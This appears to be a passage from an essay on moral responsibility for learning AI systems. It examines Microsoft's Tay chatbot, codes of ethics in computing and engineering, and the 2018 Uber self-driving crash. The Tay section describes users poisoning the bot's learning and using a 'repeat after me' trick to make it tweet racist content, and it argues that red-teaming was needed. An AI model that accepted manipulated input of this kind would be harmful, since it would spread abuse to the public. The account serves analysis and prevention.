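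The experiment most relevant to Matthias added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. When Brown had ordered the hack, they thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome than Brown was, which makes sense if they had in mind the general kind of harm rather than this particular theft. Including the developer lowered the ratings for Brown but barely changed those for the AI.

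Carro and Lagnado say that these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible even when they see the AI as a leading cause. That goes too far, because Matthias was asking whether it is fair to blame the makers, and a survey can only show that people do blame them. The developer was also careless in both versions of the story, and Königs, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would all blame a careless developer. No participant judged a developer that had run the tests properly, found nothing wrong and warned its users, which is the case the philosophers disagree about.

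## Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the code of ethics for computing

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began tweeting on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Like the lift Matthias had described twelve years earlier, it kept learning after people began using it. Microsoft had designed Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to pick up their habits of speech by talking to them. Microsoft's tagline for Tay was that it would get smarter the more people talked to it.

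Within a day Tay was tweeting that the Holocaust was "made up", that black people belonged in concentration camps and that it supported a Mexican genocide. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) attributes this to users who deliberately corrupted a bot that learned from the language of the tweets it received. News reports at the time also described a cruder trick, in which users got Tay to echo whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me", so some of the worst tweets involved no learning. Microsoft took Tay offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

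Microsoft apologised on 25 March. According to its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. They also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and called its failure to prepare for the attack a "critical oversight". The BBC reporter Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was.

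Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", so it was clear who was responsible. But this does not tell us whether Microsoft deserved blame. Kiener's lorry driver also owes the parents an answer, though he did nothing wrong. The apology supports both answers about blame, since Microsoft went on to say that it could not fully predict how people would misuse such systems without learning from mistakes.

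### Was it only hindsight?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft was at fault. They discuss learning software, meaning any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Like Matthias, they hold that even a competent team is unlikely to understand such software as well as programmers understand ordinary code, and they conclude that developers who release it to the public should expect surprises. Microsoft's developers may not have thought of this attack, but they should have allowed for Tay doing something they had not anticipated.

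Some of the argument against Microsoft depends on hindsight, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). Miller and colleagues infer from Tay's unexpected behaviour that Microsoft had no clear sense of how the bot might develop, and they call the release reckless. By that reasoning, any maker whose product ever surprised it would be reckless, even one that had taken every reasonable precaution. Recklessness normally means knowingly disregarding a risk, and Microsoft had at least tried to deal with this one.

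They reply, in effect, that they had warned of this beforehand. In 2008 the same three writers had argued that everyone who designs, buys, trains or deploys a learning agent shares the duty to avoid harm, and that not knowing what the agent will eventually do is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that the benefits of letting programs modify themselves did not justify the "enormous risks", and that they would rather have artificial agents that were "boringly predictable". Their concern therefore predates Tay. But the warnings covered all learning software, including XiaoIce, which Microsoft considered a great success, so they are weak evidence that the three foresaw Tay's failure in particular.

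What Microsoft and everybody else knew by March 2016 is better evidence. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay had prepared responses on some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Developers would hardly write such responses unless they feared that the bot might say something offensive about race. In February 2015, the news site Gawker had tricked an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*. This kind of harm was therefore foreseeable, although nobody could have predicted the particular tweets.

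Microsoft also wrote that it had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testing with that aim can show whether friendly people will enjoy a chatbot, but it reveals little about what hostile people can make it say. To find that out, a company has to ask testers to try to provoke harmful responses, a practice now called red-teaming. Miller and colleagues can make the narrower charge that Microsoft did too little to prepare for hostile users, on a platform known for them, without relying on hindsight.

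### Seventeen people reading tweets

Miller and colleagues also think that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely, especially in its first 24 hours. They claim that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and that the attackers, with no sign of success, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. This assumes that someone checks each tweet before it goes out. By most accounts, Tay posted about 96,000 tweets in roughly 16 hours, or 6,000 an hour. A person who spends ten seconds on each tweet can check 360 an hour, so the number of people reading at any one time would have to be

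6,000 ÷ 360 ≈ 17

Microsoft could have paid people to check every message for a week, or slowed Tay down so that fewer reviewers were needed. It could hardly do the same for a service with 40 million users. This kind of checking is practical for a small first release, but after that a company needs automatic filters and has to accept that they will miss some messages.

Miller and colleagues make four long-term proposals for software that learns from the public. Developers should control the environment in which it first learns, so that good examples accumulate and bad ones stay isolated. There should be better laws and something like the review boards that vet university research on human subjects. Developers should be unusually open about what they do not know. They should also test more, filter more and wait longer before release than they would with other software.

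The second duty follows from their view that Tay was an experiment on people. They use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's definition, which counts a technology as experimental if there is too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks. They argue that a university review board would probably have objected to Tay, and that Microsoft should have used volunteers and controlled what the bot was fed. Microsoft said that developers have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". It has a point, because volunteers in a laboratory do not usually behave like a Twitter mob. But a company can recruit volunteers to be nasty and learn much the same from them without making the bot's responses public.

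Miller and colleagues' example of a safer design is less convincing. Candid was a social media platform whose software learned to score users' posts as negative or positive and held back those that scored too badly. The software could do less damage than Tay because it never wrote public posts of its own. But Microsoft wanted to find out how to build a machine that talks, and it could not have learned that from software that only filters posts.

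### What the existing rules would have required

Miller and colleagues conclude that learning software needs "an entirely new set of best practices". Yet the ethics of computing already contained a good deal that applied to Tay. In 2010 a committee led by Keith Miller had published five rules on moral responsibility for computing artefacts, a term that covers any device or program that runs on a computer. In brief:

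1. The people who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with others who do so or who knowingly use it.
2. Nobody's share shrinks merely because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use.
4. Makers and users must make a reasonable effort to take account of the social and technical system around the artefact.
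5. Nobody should deceive users about the artefact or its foreseeable effects.

Under the third rule, the people who taught Tay racist slogans are responsible for doing so, but the second prevents Microsoft from using them as an excuse. The fourth required Microsoft to consider Twitter and its users as well as the bot. Miller and colleagues also accuse Microsoft of mild deception because Tay's profile picture showed a young white woman. This seems minor, since the account identified Tay as a bot and the attackers plainly knew it was one.

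The first two rules cover only foreseeable effects. They apply well to Tay, because that kind of failure was foreseeable. They offer much less guidance on a developer who takes every reasonable precaution and is still surprised, which is the case that worried Matthias.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, went further two years after Tay. Its 1992 code, still in force when Microsoft launched the bot, already asked members to evaluate computer systems thoroughly and analyse their possible risks. ACM (2018) kept that sentence as principle 2.5 of a new code, adding that members must take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the new principle forbids deploying it without "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use". Wolf and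 Miller sat on the executive committee of the task force that wrote the code.

The principle fits Tay closely. Extraordinary care before the launch would surely have included hostile testing. By its own account, Microsoft could not reliably predict the risks, so it had to choose between frequent reassessment and no deployment. Tay turned racist within a day, so a weekly review would have been too slow. Somebody would have had to read its output continuously, with the authority to stop the learning or switch off the bot, and with a threshold for doing so agreed beforehand. Microsoft acted within a day, but Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether its own staff or angry Twitter users noticed the problem first. Other parts of the code support the same conclusions. Under principle 1.2, people whose work causes unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Under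 principle 2.9, on security, the best option may be not to build the system when misuse is predictable or unavoidable.

What principle 2.5 requires of other systems is less clear. It refers to unpredictable *risks*, which are different from unpredictable behaviour. The manufacturer of the learning lifts can predict the risk fairly reliably because it knows they fail twice a year. Tay's developers had no such figure, since their experience was with a different bot and a different public, in China. The principle sensibly requires more of Microsoft than of the lift manufacturer.

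The phrase "evolves in use" causes more trouble, because a company could read it too narrowly. It could argue that a chatbot whose weights stay the same between releases does not evolve and needs no reassessment, even though users keep finding new tricks and new purposes for it. The code also doesn't define "frequent", whereas an aircraft maintenance schedule gives the number of flying hours between inspections.

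### Chess moves and Toronto

Some writers believe the difficulty is more fundamental than missing details. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because if they could have, they would have been as good at chess as it was. They gave up predicting individual moves in return for better play, but could still predict that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

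In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, a toaster's designer can imagine the bread and the heating element and check that the toaster will behave safely, and the toaster doesn't need to understand safety. This method fails for an AI system that works across many fields, including some its makers never considered, because nobody can list and check all its acts in advance. The designers would have to verify what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the machine's ethical reasoning must become a subject of engineering. They had in mind a future machine with general intelligence, but much of their description already fits AI agents, which browse the web, change files and send messages without a person approving each step.

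This is a good argument for new technical methods but a weaker one for new ethics. Developers have the same duty to make sure a product is acceptably safe before releasing it, whether it is a toaster, a chess computer or an agent. How much they must know to fulfil that duty varies, and they may not know enough about agents. If so, principle 2.5 already provides an answer, which is to reassess the system constantly or not deploy it. But the second option, applied strictly, would keep many useful systems off the market, and the code does not explain how to weigh their benefits against the risks.

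Vallor and Bekey (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* that even the best-trained networks will occasionally produce an output nobody foresaw, and that developers can hardly eliminate the possibility. IBM's question-answering system Watson beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities. By 2017 more than a dozen American cancer centres were using a version of Watson to suggest treatments. An oncologist who receives a surprising recommendation has to decide whether it is a discovery or a mistake like "Toronto". The oncologist has time to investigate, but a person supervising a self-driving car at speed does not.

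Their hardest case is a catastrophic error that no programmer introduced or could specifically have predicted, and that nobody could have prevented except by keeping the machine out of society. They ask who should provide safeguards (lawmakers, manufacturers, programmers, consumer groups or insurers) without naming a culprit, and call for a public debate about how to share the risks and benefits fairly. Unlike a customer who buys a learning machine, a bystander has not accepted any of the risk. They also recognise that society takes a risk by not using such machines where human error already does great harm.

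A code of ethics can require a developer to measure a risk, reduce it and report it honestly, but it cannot give the developer authority to decide how much of the remaining risk strangers should bear. This is a better reason to doubt that professional ethics is enough than any argument about opacity or chess. Vallor and Bekey suggest that responsible makers would release a learning machine only when its failure rate in controlled tests is markedly lower than the average human's. This test is a useful starting point, and Tay would easily have failed it. But people could reasonably set different thresholds, and a company that profits from the release is badly placed to choose one for everyone else.

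### What doctors have and developers lack

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar guidance for AI. These principles were converging on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of four institutional features that AI development lacks.

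First, doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to prioritise the patient's interests, whereas developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of their users. Second, medicine's long professional history has produced a detailed picture of what a good doctor does. Third, medicine has established methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and a large body of past cases. Fourth, a doctor who falls short may face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise.

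Mittelstadt is right about the differences, but medicine may be the wrong comparison. Civil engineers also work for companies, and the people who drive over a bridge are not their clients. Their codes put the public's safety above the employer's wishes, as ACM's code does. A common aim therefore seems helpful rather than essential. Computing has begun to build up a history and a stock of past cases, though this takes time. Mittelstadt's fourth feature is the most important, because a code without sanctions depends on the goodwill of people whose employers may want something else.

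According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), ACM hoped to put computing workers on a par with doctors, lawyers and the clergy. But ACM's enforcement procedure is for complaints about its own members. Even if every engineer on the Tay project had belonged to ACM, the procedure could have applied to them only as individuals, and not to Microsoft, which put Tay on Twitter. Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk AI, but he also wants companies to have ethical duties, not just the individuals who work for them.

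### Do developers take any notice?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code can influence people who face no penalty for ignoring it. They found that explicitly telling participants to consider the ACM code had no observable effect on their answers, compared with those of a control group. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who responded to 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision.

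That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve software by publishing a document, but it doesn't show that codes are useless. With 168 participants split evenly, an experiment would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which might still be worth having across a whole industry. The experiment also tested only the text of a code, which people read once before answering questions about imaginary projects. It didn't test the effect of training under a code for years and risking being struck off for breaking it, as doctors do.

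In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) cite a study based on invented scenarios as evidence that the code had no impact on practitioners' work, but answers to such scenarios can't establish that. For their own study, they interviewed six people at five firms that developed AI, ranging from a business with fewer than 25 employees to a multinational with over 100,000. All six agreed that it was useful to consider ethics, but said that their own development practices did not do so. One, a chief technology officer, avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understood it differently and could decide that it did not apply to them.

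The interviewees cared about some issues that ethicists discuss under other names. All five companies wanted their own developers to be able to understand how a system worked, although only three had taken clear action. They were more fatalistic about predictability, and tended to treat some unpredictable behaviour as inevitable. This is correct for neural networks, but it becomes a problem when developers do nothing further about it, because under principle 2.5 being unable to predict the risks is the reason to watch the system more closely.

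One interviewee, who developed a healthcare product, said that strict regulation settled most ethical questions in advance, so the team thought about them even less. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. The first claim seems right, but the developer's remark seems to contradict the second. A team that relies on regulations to settle ethical questions is poorly prepared for a failure that the regulations do not cover. Six interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes were, and both studies describe the industry before chatbots became an everyday product.

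### New wording in 2025 and 2026

Engineering bodies have been revising their rules for AI, often with engineers who use it in mind. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors, makes licence holders completely responsible for their work, however much of it AI has done, and requires them to keep detailed records of inputs and outputs. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers changed its code in March 2026. Under the revised code (ICE, 2026), members cannot delegate accountability to AI, must disclose how much they use it, and must pay particular attention to work that others have done with its help. They should also consider "unknowns" and the possibility that new technologies will not perform as expected. The institution can discipline members who breach the code.

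An example from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) shows why these changes are modest. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considers an engineer who uses AI to write a groundwater report and to draft plans for altering groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only glances at the plans. The client then finds that some dimensions do not line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing. The board held that using the tool was acceptable but that failing to supervise its work was unethical. It compared the AI to an intern whose suggestions an engineer should question before accepting. It also relied on its earlier opinions about drafting software and a CD-ROM advertised as letting anybody design a highway.

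The board did not need a new rule, and the society does not seem to have felt that it needed one either. The latest amendment listed in NSPE's (2026) history of its code dates from 2019 and concerns dignity and discrimination. According to ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, the accountancy profession's international ethics board similarly thinks that AI may challenge its code but does not break it. An accountant who cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level may have to decline the work, which is close to ACM's "or it should not be deployed".

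Rules that make professionals answerable for each piece of work rely on their being able to check it first. An engineer can inspect a drawing before sealing it, and an accountant can check a figure before signing. The makers of a chatbot cannot check its answers in this way, because it produces them after release, in conversations the makers will mostly never see. The rules therefore do not transfer easily to people who build such tools.

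The new British *Statement of Ethical Principles* (Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering, 2026) does apply to makers. Under its new fifth principle, on responsibility for the future of technology, engineers are to do the following as far as is reasonably practicable: consider the risks of AI and autonomous technologies fully, anticipate "wider and emergent consequences" and possible misuse, and take proportionate precautions where the harm could be serious or irreversible. Microsoft failed to anticipate misuse in the case of Tay. The statement is explicitly not a set of rules, though, and leaves the detail to the codes of individual institutions. The Engineering Council (2026) announced a working group on engineering ethics to build on it.

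Computing societies have mostly responded through policy statements and standards rather than their codes of ethics. According to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), ACM's US policy committee called for clear responsibility and strong monitoring of AI agents. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a 2026 brief from another ACM body, which found that neither the White House's policy framework nor new guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies fully settles who is accountable for what agents do. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has turned to technical standards, and its standards arm, IEEE SA, lists 2863-2026 as a new one. According to mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE P2863* (2026), it is 77 pages long and covers AI governance, including red-teaming, incident response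 and ethics oversight. It provides the kind of detail that principle 2.5 lacks and is addressed to organisations, as Mittelstadt wanted. But IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The most demanding proposal comes from NSPE (2023), which holds that anyone who designs, develops or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as a professional engineer. Developers who could lose a licence would have a reason to refuse an employer who wanted to skip the hostile testing. The change would be larger than it sounds, because most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing. People who build a driverless car's software would therefore face stricter requirements than most people who design its brakes do now.

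## The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Most accounts describe her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was the kind of bystander Vallor and Bekey had in mind, someone who bears some of the risk without having accepted it.

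The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to show how much of the failure came from machine learning and how much from human decisions.

### The last six seconds

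The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predict where it would go, and steer or slow the car to avoid it.

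| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
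| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as someone walking across the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along that lane. As a result, none of its predictions put her in the car's path until the last second and a half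 before the crash.

By then the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had restricted hard braking. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

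The limit on how fast braking could build up was important in itself. At that rate, the car needed

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

to reach its full permitted braking, and it had 1.2 seconds left. Even without the one-second delay, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at the same moment under the new limit would have hit her at less than 25 mph, a speed that pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

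The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before the crash and kept looking there for five seconds. She had put her phone there before setting off, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

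The NTSB also found that Herzberg was crossing illegally, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the spot, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death.

### What Uber had switched off or left out

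The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But the British research centre Thatcham also recreated the crash on a closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system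 would take priority.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using a phone, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving group employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

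### Learned labels and written rules

Only the unstable labels look like a failure of machine learning. Developers normally train object-recognition software on examples, and Uber's engineers could not have known what theirs would call a woman pushing a bicycle at night. The NTSB says that such systems rely on machine learning but does not say which parts of Uber's software were trained. Design choices may also have affected the labels. In one passage the NTSB says that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although elsewhere it treats that omission as a separate limitation.

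The rest of the failure came from ordinary rules and decisions. People chose to discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and they chose the braking limits, the one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften an impact. Changing any one of several of these choices might have saved Herzberg, even if the labels had been no better. If the software had kept her earlier positions, for instance, they would have shown something moving steadily across the road, even without a correct label. Uber made this change and others after the crash. In its own simulation, the new software labelled her correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

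The two kinds of failure are connected, however. Uber delayed braking because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in a system under development. The software's unpredictability therefore influenced the design as a known weakness that the engineers had to compensate for. They relied on the operator to do that, after the company had made her job harder.

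Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to calling the crash an accident. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". This is close to the legal idea of foreseeability. Uber's operators said they often met jaywalkers, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that moved into the road, so it could hardly claim that nobody expected a pedestrian to cross in the wrong place.

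### One conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of March 2018, on terms it did not disclose. A year later, a county prosecutor in Arizona announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person to face charges, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on a company phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

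Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Uber had been negligent. The case against it would have been strong, since this kind of harm was foreseeable and a second operator or regular checks of the videos would have been a small burden compared with a death. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. But the NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

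### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to how the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. That person protects the technology instead, because the public continues to believe that the machine is sound and the human was at fault.

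One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the pumps supplying cooling water, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising automation suddenly had to fly by hand. They held the nose too high, the plane stalled, and 228 people died.

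Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, but the technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that they could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story reached the press. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anybody has investigated it properly. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, because within days the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged.

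It is less clear that Vasquez had little control. She could have braked at any time, and Uber had told her to watch the road and stay off her phone. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who were trying to save the plane, she was not doing her job. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that people supervising a car on a boring road could not possibly pay attention unless they were actually driving. If that were literally true, no operator would deserve any blame. But even if people cannot avoid lapses of concentration, most can avoid having a television show on.

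Still, boredom made this sort of misconduct likely. People become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare, an effect that researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate and as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true, since she chose to look away and Uber, which had already caught 18 of its operators using their phones, could have predicted that some would.

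Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone therefore fits Vasquez only in part. It applies to people who get blame they do not deserve, and Vasquez deserved some of hers. However, she was the only person the law punished, although other people's decisions had made one employee's inattention enough to let the car hit someone. Her obvious guilt made it easier to overlook theirs.

### Four gaps on one road

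The criminal case dealt with blame, but people who ask who was responsible for a death often want more than to assign blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The paper discusses the Tempe crash only briefly, but the NTSB's findings allow a fuller test of these categories.

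The culpability gap, which is essentially the one Matthias described, hardly existed in Tempe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least at first sight, to blame Uber for testing features that were not yet safe on a public road, and Arizona's authorities for allowing this in order to attract technology companies. Identifying the individuals to blame within Uber is harder. Whoever set the braking limits could say that the operator was there to brake, and whoever removed the second operator could say that the first was trained to cope. This problem of many hands would have existed even if the software had contained no machine learning.

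Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are particularly concerned that engineers may fail to discuss with each other what they are building and why. After the crash, Uber had little trouble explaining itself. It gave investigators a playback of the sensor data and told them why it had delayed braking. According to Streetsblog USA, it also acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job was. The gap in accountability existed inside the company before the crash. Uber's trainers were preparing operators for jaywalkers while its software made almost no provision for them, and nobody seems to have connected the two facts.

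The third duty, public accountability, requires public bodies to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. Arizona had very little to explain because it required no application to test a car with an operator inside, so no official had to judge whether Uber's precautions were adequate. Federal regulators invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor assessed them. By November 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone.

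The investigation provided a forum of sorts after the crash, and the NTSB later presented its findings to a US Senate committee, but the agency can only make recommendations. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, yet 20 months later any other company could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people may fail in this duty because they do not realise they have it, or because they lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Uber had both problems. It had no safety division, so assessing the risks as a whole was nobody's main job. It recognised that operators should not use phones, but rarely checked whether they obeyed. The gap in active responsibility was the widest of the four, and the most directly connected with Herzberg's death. When Uber resumed testing, it had three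 safeguards that required no advance in machine learning: a safety department, two people in each car, and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Fatalism, deflationism and quick fixes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use their distinctions to criticise most earlier answers to the problem. They call Matthias a fatalist because he treats the gap as a new and intractable result of machines that learn. They reply that companies and bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before learning machines did, and that better design can reduce them. The Tempe crash supports this reply, but it does not directly test Matthias's argument because, as far as anyone has reported, the car's software did not change itself on the road.

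Deflationists think that the gap is neither new nor a problem. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges occasionally collapse without anybody being culpable, and that society accepts this if the risk is fairly distributed and "as low as technologically feasible". They would say the same about robots. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that this argument assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers have established such standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for an AI system. Engineers should not settle that question alone, because a profession's standards may reflect its members' interests. For this reason, courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to let doctors' opinions decide what counts as acceptable practice.

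This is a good objection, but it matters little in a case like Tempe. Even without an agreed standard for self-driving cars, anyone could see that one barely supervised person was a poor substitute for automatic emergency braking. The objection would matter more if Uber had taken every precaution known at the time and one of its cars had still killed someone.

Finally, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technique or a new law can close the gaps by itself. The most popular technical fix is explainable AI, systems whose workings people can inspect and understand. They consider it neither sufficient nor necessary. Uber's car recorded each change of label and prediction, which greatly helped the investigators but did not prevent Herzberg's death. A manager who knowingly puts an inexplicable car on the road can be culpable precisely because nobody can explain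 what it does.

The legal fixes include compensation without proof of fault and legal personhood for machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a rich company can afford to pay, and that liability law only deals with harm that somebody can prove. For example, about 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody was hurt, so nobody could have claimed damages, but that was when somebody should have intervened. They somewhat underrate the law, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to watch its operators' videos. They accept that legal and technical measures could be part of a broader approach, and recommend basing it on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons.

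### An experiment on the public

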